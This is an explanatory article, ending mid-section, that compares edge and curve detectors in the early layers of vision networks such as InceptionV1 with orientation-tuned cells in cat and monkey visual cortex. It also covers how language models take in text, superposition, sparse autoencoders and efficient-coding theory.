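# Early-layer feature detectors: from edge filters in vision networks to the first layers of language models

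## What are sensory neurons, edge filters and early layers?

An early-layer feature detector is a unit near the input of an artificial neural network that responds to one simple property of the data. In networks that classify images, many of these units respond to edges, the lines along which brightness changes sharply. Cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys also respond to edges, and physiologists described those cells in 1959. The first layers of language models contain units that respond to particular short runs of words and word fragments. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have compared these units to sensory neurons.

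An artificial neuron is much simpler than a nerve cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Networks stack these neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The early layers are the ones nearest the input. In a language model, the term usually covers between the first tenth and the first third of the network.

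### From the eye to the cortex

Light entering the eye falls on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue. Its photoreceptors, the rods and cones, absorb the light and change how much of a chemical messenger they release onto the next cells. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *The Retina*, describe the main route out of the eye as a chain of three cells. Photoreceptors signal to bipolar cells, which signal to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The retina processes the signal before it leaves the eye. Photoreceptors produce graded electrical activity, and the retina's circuitry converts it into action potentials, brief all-or-nothing pulses also called spikes. Other retinal cells connect sideways and help keep the eye sensitive to contrast in both dim and bright light.

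Most fibres of the optic nerve end in the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain. According to StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Visual Pathway* (2022), most of the fibres leaving it run to the primary visual cortex, or V1, which older papers call the striate cortex. A signal therefore passes through at least four cells before it reaches a cell in V1, namely a photoreceptor, a bipolar cell, a ganglion cell and a geniculate cell.

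In the strict biological sense, used in Macmillan's *The Nervous System Uses Signaling Circuits Composed of Multiple Neurons*, a sensory neuron is a receptor or input cell that carries signals from a sense organ toward the brain and spinal cord. Cells that relay those signals onward are interneurons, so a V1 cell is an interneuron. Usage is often looser. *Neural Circuits* (2001), by Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, applies the related word "afferent" to cells that carry information farther inward within the brain, and Monash University's physiology course page *Visual cortical neurons* introduces V1 cells as sensory neurons. The comparison with artificial networks usually relies on the loose sense, because it usually concerns V1. An image network has no photoreceptors, so it starts by learning how to process brightness values that have already been measured.

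### How Hubel and Wiesel found cells tuned to orientation

Most of the biology in the comparison comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the cat's visual cortex in 1958 and later won a Nobel Prize. Their basic concept was the receptive field, which they defined in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence a cell's firing. An artificial neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect the neuron's output.

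Stephen Kuffler had already mapped the receptive fields of ganglion cells and found them round, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects. Light on the centre of an "on-centre" cell raises its firing rate, and light on the surrounding ring lowers it; an "off-centre" cell does the reverse. Light spread over the whole field excites an on-centre cell less than a spot that just fills the centre. The cell therefore responds mainly to contrast, and the overall level of light has little effect on it. As Hubel explained in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), its response to a scene hardly changes when the sun goes behind a cloud.

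Hubel and Wiesel planned to extend Kuffler's mapping to the brain. They lowered a fine tungsten electrode into the cortex of an anaesthetised cat, listened to the spikes of one cell at a time, and shone light or dark spots onto the retina. For about a month the cortical cells barely responded. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours. It did not respond for the first three or four hours, then fired a sudden burst as they slid a glass slide carrying a black dot into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

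The first full paper, Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), is based on close study of 45 cells. In one cell, a small round spot of light at the centre of its field produced a weak response, and a large spot covering the whole field produced none. A slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long drove the cell strongly when upright and had no effect when horizontal. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by adding up the excitatory and inhibitory effects of light across the field. The upright slit covered a long strip in which light excites the cell and avoided the inhibitory flanks on either side. The horizontal slit covered only a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so the two effects cancelled.

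A tuning curve records this kind of preference. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plots the cell's firing rate against it. In an example from MIT's *The Neural Control of Vision*, a V1 cell fires most to a horizontal bar moving downward, fires less as the bar tilts further from horizontal, and does not fire when the horizontal bar moves upward. Hubel and Wiesel judged that turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response greatly. Carandini and Ferster later measured a somewhat broader curve in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex* (2000), with spiking falling to half its peak about 23 degrees from the best orientation. The voltage inside the cell fell off more slowly, reaching half its peak at about 38 degrees. The cell spikes only when its voltage crosses a threshold, which removes many weak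 responses to badly oriented bars. An artificial neuron's nonlinear function can sharpen tuning in the same way.

### Simple and complex cells

By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had sorted 303 cortical cells into two classes, and they called 233 of them simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight, parallel borders between them. An experimenter who has mapped these regions with small spots of light can roughly predict the cell's response to any other shape. Moving a line sideways off its best position usually ends the response.

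The other 70 were complex cells. A complex cell also responds to one orientation, but the line can fall anywhere in the receptive field. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge across about 16 degrees, although no map of excitatory and inhibitory spots could account for its behaviour. The proportions are rough because Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they acknowledged that some of these might have shown complex properties on further testing.

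Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the brain might build simple and complex cells. If several on-centre geniculate cells with receptive fields in a row all excite one cortical cell, a line of light along the row activates them together, and the cortical cell behaves as a simple cell. If many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly staggered positions all excite one further cell, a line at that orientation activates some of them wherever it falls, and the further cell behaves as a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel called these schemes tentative, and in 1981 Hubel still described the exact wiring behind orientation tuning as unknown. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) found both cell classes in monkeys, with smaller receptive fields on average and greater sensitivity to changes in orientation than in cats.

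### The arithmetic of an edge filter

A convolutional network, the type that first made edge filters familiar in machine learning, detects edges with the same kind of addition. A filter is a small set of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the input, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, adds the products, moves the filter along one step and repeats. Take a row of six brightness values, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is dark on the left and bright on the right, and slide the filter (−1, 0, 1) along it:

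| Values under the filter | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) | 0 |

The output is 0, 1, 1, 0, which is zero where brightness is constant and positive around the step. Because the weights add up to zero, uniform light of any strength produces no output, just as diffuse light does not activate a simple cell. If the row runs from bright to dark instead, the output becomes 0, −1, −1, 0. A nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero then removes this response, so detecting that edge takes a second filter with the signs reversed, (1, 0, −1).

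Images have two dimensions, so image filters are small grids. Three stacked rows of (−1, 0, 1) respond to vertical edges, and the same grid turned by 90 degrees responds to horizontal ones. The network applies each filter at every position in the image to produce a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps.

Physiologists and computer scientists describe the shape of edge-detecting fields with one formula, the Gabor function. It multiplies a wave by a bell curve, so that a set of parallel stripes fades out with distance from the centre. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, use it to give the weight at position (i, j) of the filter:

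$$w(i,j)=\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}+\phi\right)$$

$$u=i\cos\theta+j\sin\theta,\qquad v=-i\sin\theta+j\cos\theta$$

Here u measures distance across the stripes and v measures distance along them. The five parameters do the following:

- The orientation θ turns the whole pattern. With i running horizontally, θ = 0 gives vertical stripes.
- The wavelength λ is the distance from one positive stripe to the next, and so sets how wide a bar the filter responds to best.
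- The phase φ slides the stripes underneath the bell curve. At 0 degrees a positive stripe sits in the middle with a negative one on each side, which suits a bright bar. At 90 degrees one side is positive and the other negative, which suits an edge. At 180 degrees the signs of the bar filter swap, and it responds to a dark bar.
- The width σ sets how much of the image the bell curve covers. A large σ relative to λ lets more stripes show.
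- The aspect ratio γ sets the filter's length along the stripes. At γ = 0.5 the bell curve is twice as long as it is wide, and a longer filter tolerates less tilt.

Apart from scaling, the toy filter (−1, 0, 1) is a very small Gabor filter. In one dimension, with λ = 4 and φ = −90 degrees, the wave takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at positions −1, 0 and 1, and the bell curve shrinks both ends equally. The formula is a convenient description of cells in the cortex rather than a law. Mély and Serre note that the derivatives of a bell curve also fit the cells very well.

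Their full model of a simple cell is $y=f(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum of the image values x followed by a nonlinear function f, which is also the definition of an artificial neuron. Complex cells need a second stage. In what vision scientists call the energy model, two Gabor filters differ only in phase, by 90 degrees, and the model squares their outputs and adds them. As a striped pattern drifts across the field, the two outputs vary like a cosine and a sine, so the sum of their squares stays the same. Swapping light and dark flips the sign of both outputs, and squaring removes the signs. The combined unit therefore keeps its preferred orientation but tolerates changes in position and reversals of contrast. Not every complex cell tolerates these reversals. The cell that Hubel and Wiesel tested with vertical edges switched from excitation to inhibition when they exchanged the bright and dark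 sides.

### How a language model takes in text

Most current language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of integers rather than letters. A separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. It might cut "lighthouse" into "light" and "house". The program then replaces each token with its number on the list. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that this sequence is the model's only "sensory" input.

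The model looks up each token's number in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later layers have access to the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

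A typical layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multilayer perceptron). For each position, an attention head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions, and copies in a blend of information according to those proportions. A head that gives nearly all its weight to the previous token would bring information about "light" to the position of "house". The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes $f(w\cdot x)$ on the residual stream at one position, then adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active it is. An MLP neuron can therefore respond to the pair "light", "house" only if an attention head has already moved information from one position to the other. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible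 next token.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a vertical edge at a certain spot or the fact that a passage is in Korean. The network may represent it with a single neuron or with a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. This can work because few features are present in any one input, and those few seldom interfere with each other. Sharing makes individual neurons hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

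A sparse autoencoder separates features that share neurons. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The idea is related to sparse coding, which vision scientists had used to explain edge filters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that in a one-layer transformer, 512 neurons encoded tens of thousands of features, and that both human and automated analyses found far more of the features than of the neurons to be interpretable. Larger dictionaries split features into finer ones, so the number of features researchers find in a model depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

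### Three claims inside one analogy

The *Primer* traces the comparison with sensory neurons to *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. In this comparison, early neurons respond to shallow patterns, mostly short runs of tokens. Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract things. For example, one represents numbers only when they count people. Late neurons resemble motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles, because they directly raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues go further and describe some early processing in a language model as perception.

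This is a weak claim if it is only about the order of layers. The comparison with V1 and image networks is stronger, because researchers know those detectors in detail. It combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that early layers do the same job in vision and language models, which is to detect simple, local properties of the raw input, while later layers detect objects or meanings. This claim is weaker to the extent that the first layers of a language model already represent meaning.

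A separate claim is that early layers do this job in a similar way, by combining simple detectors into complex ones, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for the cortex. Tuning curves cannot settle this, because two different mechanisms can produce the same curve. To test the claim, researchers have to examine the weights that connect one detector to the next, or change one detector and measure the effect on another.

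The last claim, universality, is that the same detectors appear in every model trained on similar data. Researchers test this by training several networks from different random starting weights and checking whether each detector in one has a counterpart in the others. This claim has the greatest practical value for interpretability because, if it holds, researchers who understand a detector in one language model don't have to work it out again in the next.

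## What do the early layers of a vision network detect?

The first edge filters to become famous in machine learning belong to AlexNet, a convolutional network that won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, with separate weights for red, green and blue. *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*, a summary of the paper, describes some trained filters as selective for patterns of a particular orientation and spacing, and others for colour. The network ran on two graphics processors, and the filters on one became largely insensitive to colour while those on the other became colour-specific.

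Anyone can inspect a first-layer filter by drawing its weights as a small picture, because each weight applies to one pixel. A deeper weight applies to the output of another neuron, so it means little until someone knows what that neuron detects. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gave this as the reason researchers often looked at first-layer weights and rarely at later ones. Chris Olah and a team at the AI company OpenAI tried to interpret later layers by working out what each neuron responds to, then reading the weights between the neurons they understood.

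### Five layers of InceptionV1

The team worked mostly on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers built to classify photographs in ImageNet, the dataset used in the contest AlexNet won. By 2020 the team had sorted all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families. A "neuron" here means one filter, which the network applies at every position in the image.

The team relied mainly on two methods. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's output, so any pattern in the finished picture is there because it increased that output. The other method collects dataset examples, which are real photographs that produce a high output. The team also checked which neurons in the previous layer had the largest weights to the neuron being studied.

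| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| 2 (conv2d1) | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast with more tolerance for position |
| 3 (conv2d2) | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | 256 | Early curves, high-low frequency detectors, small circles, triangles |
| 5 (mixed3b) | 480 | Object boundaries, full curves, spirals, fur |

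Most first-layer neurons are either Gabor filters or colour contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side of their receptive field and roughly the opposite hue on the other, such as blue beside yellow. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond better to a single long line than to a Gabor pattern of parallel stripes. The same layer has the first shape detectors, although they are not strict. A tiny-curve detector, for instance, also responds moderately to a straight edge tangent to the curve.

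Some fourth-layer neurons detect the absence of something. Almost all of a black-and-white detector's large weights connect it to colour detectors, and nearly all of those weights are negative, so it is active only where none of the colours is present. Other neurons in this layer respond to triangles, but the next layer often uses them simply to detect several edges at once. A family's name describes what excites its neurons, which may differ from what the network uses them for.

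The fifth layer mixes simple and complicated detectors. Some of its neurons still respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another. Others respond to the boundary between two objects, to fur that parts in a particular direction, or, crudely, to very small heads. The fur detectors probably exist partly because ImageNet has many dog photographs. Olah estimated that the team understood about 80 per cent of early vision in InceptionV1, compared with about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network.

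### One circuit in full: from Gabor filters to complex Gabors

A circuit is a set of neurons and the weights that connect them. The simplest circuit in InceptionV1 combines Gabor filters in the first layer to form complex Gabors in the second. Like a complex cell, a complex Gabor still responds when an edge shifts slightly or its light and dark sides swap.

Gabor filters in the first layer nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one filter's weighted sum at some position is r, its partner's is −r. The network then applies the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two neurons output max(0, r) and max(0, −r). At most one of these is above zero. A second-layer neuron that adds them with equal positive weights therefore receives

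$$\max(0,r)+\max(0,-r)=|r|$$

which is the size of the response without its sign. The toy filter (−1, 0, 1) and its negative (1, 0, −1) show the effect on a row of six brightness values:

| Brightness values | r at each position | max(0, r) | max(0, −r) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

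The sum is the same for both edges, so the combined detector marks where the edge is and discards its direction of contrast.

One pair is not enough to tolerate shifts in position, because |r| drops to zero twice in every cycle as a striped pattern drifts across the filter. A second pair, offset by a quarter of a wavelength as in the energy model, fills those holes. If φ is how far the pattern has drifted, as an angle, the four rectified outputs add up to

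$$|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

times the strength of the pattern. This quantity never falls below 1 or rises above √2, about 1.41. Unlike the energy model's sum of squares, it ripples, but the response never disappears.

The trained network is less tidy than this idealised version. Its complex Gabors receive positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters that are negatives of each other. The second layer's filters are only one position wide, so a single weight links each first-layer neuron to each second-layer one, which makes the connections easy to read. These weights are direct evidence that the network builds a tolerant detector by adding up stricter ones. Hubel and Wiesel proposed the same general idea for complex cells.

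In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the same arrangement, which they call "unioning over cases", much deeper in InceptionV1. One group of neurons detects left-facing dog heads, another detects right-facing ones, and both excite a neuron that responds to either.

### How short edges become curves

A curve is a chain of short edges, each turned slightly from the one before. The top of a circle, for example, climbs on the left, runs flat in the middle and descends on the right. A neuron can detect this arc if it has positive weights from detectors of climbing edges on the left, flat edges in the middle and descending edges on the right. The full arc activates all three groups of inputs, whereas a straight horizontal line activates only the middle group and produces a small sum.

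InceptionV1 builds curve detectors in stages. In his summary of the research for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah lists the stages as Gabor filters, rough "proto-lines", lines and early curves, and finally full curves. At each stage, a detector has positive weights from simpler detectors that lie along the tangent of its own shape, which is the direction the curve runs at that point. Line detectors also use colour. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, and negative weights from neurons that detect a change of colour along it.

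Olah and colleagues examined the last stage most closely. The connection from one early curve detector to one full curve detector is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector thus adds up evidence for a matching small curve at every point along its length. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses the full detector. If the early detector is rotated slightly relative to the full one, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the arc that it fits better.

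Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The team called this weak response an echo. The full detectors in the fifth layer have no echo, probably because of the negative weights. The weight grids are slightly simplified. InceptionV1 computes each connection in two steps with a rectifier between them, but the team multiplied the steps together and left the rectifier out.

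### The evidence that curve detectors detect curves

The team chose curves as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons beyond the first layer detect anything meaningful. Some sceptics held that image networks rely mostly on texture, and that a neuron that appears to detect a shape might be responding to something that accompanies the shape. Edge filters were uncontroversial, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. The team identified ten neurons in the fifth layer as curve detectors, each for a different orientation and all suited to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

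Feature visualisation produced curves for all ten neurons, even when the team added a term that rewarded varied images. Photographs showed in more detail what the neurons respond to. One of them, neuron 379, is active at about 11 per cent of image positions. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 image samples by eye without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The neuron responded most strongly to well-formed curves at the expected orientation, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation pushed its weighted sum furthest below zero.

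Strong responses are rare, though, so the neuron may spend most of its active time responding weakly to other things. The team therefore weighted each level of response by its size and frequency. By this measure, images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To check, it traced some responses back to the fourth-layer neurons that had caused them and found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. This makes the explanation credible, but 55 per cent on its own would be modest support for the name "curve detector".

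Tests with controlled images give stronger support. The team took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. That detector's response fell gradually as the response of the detector for the next orientation rose. The detectors' tuning curves overlap and together cover most of the circle. The team also drew artificial curves so that it could vary one property at a time. Simple line drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

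Sharp corners were a harder test, because a corner also contains edges at several orientations. A corner partially activated the neuron when one arm of the corner lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response grew as the team gradually rounded the corner into an arc, as it should if the neuron detects curvature and not just edges at the right angle. In the same experiments, tiny changes in a drawn curve, barely visible to a person, sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations. The neurons are reliable on ordinary images, but this fragility isn't visible in their tuning curves, which are smooth because they are averages.

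These tests don't show how the neuron computes its output, so Olah and colleagues examined the weights. From the incoming connections, they worked out how the neuron detects curves. From the outgoing connections, they found that later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. They saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves activates the neuron, but acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

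In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tried to build the same detectors by hand, setting the weights to follow the procedure they believed InceptionV1 had learned. According to Olah, a short program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The Alignment Newsletter puts the total at about 50,000 weights, which the builder set without looking at the originals. The handmade neurons responded to artificial curves of various radii and orientations much as the natural ones do. Unlike the natural ones, they could not handle changes of colour and texture. The team had therefore understood how the network represents the shape of a curve, and some of the weights it left out probably provide the tolerance for colour and texture.

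The curve circuit's fifty thousand weights are too many to explain one at a time, but researchers could explain them together because the ten curve detectors are nearly the same detector at ten angles, and the pattern of weights feeding each one turns with it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such families, whose members can differ in orientation, size or hue. Lines need only half a circle of orientations, because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. In colour contrast detectors, swapping the two opposite hues has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees. Once researchers understand one member of a family, they can largely predict the weights of the rest. Shah estimates that this reduced the amount to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

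### Detectors that nobody had predicted

Computer vision researchers had good reason to expect curve detectors, since physiologists had already found cells that respond to curves. Explaining neurons that nobody expected is a harder test of the method. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues studied fifteen such neurons in the fourth layer. Each responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

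The photographs that activate these neurons usually show a sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background, such as the fine head feathers of a hummingbird. Some have no object boundary between the two regions, as with the text of a watermark. To test the interpretation, Schubert and colleagues generated patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse texture on the other, then varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

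The weights turned out to be simpler than the list of inputs suggests. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a few shared patterns that add up to a large table of numbers, reduced the third-layer inputs to two groups of neurons. One group responds to fine texture of any orientation and the other to coarse texture of any orientation. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups and differ only in where they place the positive and negative weights. Writing H and L for the activity of the fine and coarse groups on each side, the weighted sum of a detector for fine detail on the left is roughly

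$$(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})+(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}})$$

A texture that fills the whole field cancels out because its left and right terms are equal. Fine detail on the left and blur on the right make both brackets positive. The fourth layer does the same arithmetic as an edge filter, but applies it to maps of texture that earlier layers have computed.

High-low frequency detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked fifth-layer neurons by the total strength of their connections from the fifteen detectors, and eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries of some kind. One of these neurons responds to vertical boundaries and receives input from high-low frequency detectors as well as detectors for edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. It has strong positive weights from detectors for fine detail on the left and detectors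 for fine detail on the right, so it responds to a change of texture in either direction. Complex Gabors respond to a change in brightness in either direction by the same means.

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, these neurons are 29 to 33 per cent of the way from input to output. The same split into a fine and a coarse group appeared in AlexNet and in versions of Inception and ResNet. InceptionV1 connects its third and fourth layers through a narrow intermediate step, which could by itself have produced the split, but the split also appeared in networks without that step. Neuroscientists have since reported similar cells in the visual cortex of mice.

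These comparisons support the claim that vision networks share their early features, but they cover only a few hand-picked families. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four architectures, and in models trained on photographs of places as well as on ImageNet, but called their evidence for universality anecdotal. In their view, a convincing test would show the same features in many networks, connected by the same weights.

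### Messy filters and missing detectors

InceptionV1 is a slightly awkward example of edge filters. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described its first-layer Gabor and colour contrast filters as "messy" compared with those of other networks. Training adjusts each layer using an error signal that travels backwards from the output. The filters are probably messy because Google trained the network in 2014, when engineers lacked some of the techniques that keep this signal strong in the earliest layers. Olah and colleagues point to a later version trained with one of these techniques, batch normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer during training. Its first-layer filters are visibly cleaner.

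Sorting the neurons into families also took a good deal of human judgement. The team suspected that some families reflect real divisions in the network, but called many others categories of convenience. It wrote whole articles about a few families but spent only a few minutes on many other neurons. The fifth layer was especially hard to sort because many of its neurons are too specialised to count as simple shape detectors but not specific to any object. The share of neurons counted as "line detectors" therefore depends partly on how the team defined that category.

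More seriously, some neurons respond to several unrelated things. If five meanings share one neuron and five more share a neuron in the next layer, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Superposition would produce such neurons, and it can also hide features that have no neuron of their own. The curve family showed signs of both hidden features and shared neurons. Its ten detectors leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, and the same layer contains "double curve" neurons that respond to curves at two very different angles.

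In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the same five layers using sparse autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations those detectors did not cover. The network detected these curves with combinations of neurons, which examining one neuron at a time could not reveal.

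Gorton also split several mixed neurons. One second-layer neuron that the original team had failed to categorise split into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A boundary detector with a bias towards fur split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. A double-curve neuron split into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. To test whether this last feature was an artefact of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact. Gorton presents these splits as examples and did not measure how often they succeed across the network.

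Even the number of curve detectors depends on the tool used to find them. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of one continuous curved shape in the network's activity, which a single multidimensional feature can capture. If so, it matters little whether researchers count ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 or thirty.

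### Does convolution force the result?

Networks seem to learn edge filters even without the convolutional design that AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet share, which supports the case for universality. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing in the design favours small, local patterns. According to Olah and colleagues, such networks still learn Gabor filters when trained on images, with many copies at different positions, orientations and sizes. An ordinary convolutional network reuses each filter at every position, so it learns separate copies only for different orientations and sizes.

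Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond equally to every orientation. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but it developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The features were much the same whether engineers built in the rotated copies or training produced them.

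Vision transformers are a more relevant comparison today because they process images much as language models process text. The model cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses learned weights to turn the pixels of each patch into a vector. This patch embedding corresponds to a token's embedding in a language model, and attention heads then move information between patches. Each number in the embedding is a weighted sum of pixels, so its weights form a filter, as in the first layer of a convolutional network. But the filter moves by a whole patch at a time, so it never covers parts of two neighbouring patches.

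*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes what vision transformers detect at every depth. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of three models, a standard image classifier and the more general-purpose CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Colours and lines are common in the early layers, and objects and their parts become more common later. At every layer, both the researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field found features easier to interpret than single neurons. This is one reason to compare features rather than neurons across architectures.

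The patch grid affects the transformer's earliest features. One of them detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies entirely inside a single patch. A convolutional filter avoids this problem because it moves in small steps, so some position always covers the whole corner. Other early features in the transformer respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows there, because the transformer receives each patch's position as an extra input.

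Curve detectors still appear within the first few layers. Each responds to curves at a specific angle, and together they cover the full circle. For one feature that detects the upper half of a curve, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a sequence much like the one in InceptionV1. Colour contrast features in the first layer feed a line detector, which feeds a simple curve detector, and both of these detectors feed the final one. The evidence for this circuit is less direct than the weight grids in InceptionV1. The study used gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity alters another, to estimate how much each feature affects the next, averaging over all the patches in an image. This method identifies which features contribute to the curve detector, but not how the attention heads combine pieces of a curve from different patches.

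## Why do edge filters appear without being designed in?

Fully connected networks and vision transformers learn edge filters too, so convolution can't be the main cause. That leaves the statistics of natural images and what a network or an animal must do with those images. Long before AlexNet, theorists studied both to explain the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in V1.

### Removing redundancy

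In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory relays remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted. This idea became known as efficient coding.

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, explains how to measure redundancy. If H is the average information in a message, in bits, and C is the most that the same symbols could carry, then the redundancy is

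$$R = 1-\frac{H}{C}$$

Atick gives the example of an imaginary creature whose four DNA bases occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that uses one bit for the most common base, two for the next and three for each of the others averages 1.75 bits per base, the minimum possible. A code that uses two bits for every base therefore has a redundancy of 12.5 per cent.

Photographs are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Atick and Redlich calculated how the retina should recode images, which they described by spatial frequency f, which is higher for finer detail. In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/f². A filter of strength K(f) changes the power to K(f)²/f². Uncorrelated outputs require equal power at every frequency, so K(f) must be proportional to f. Such a filter strengthens fine detail and weakens broad, even areas, as the centre-surround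 cells of the retina do.

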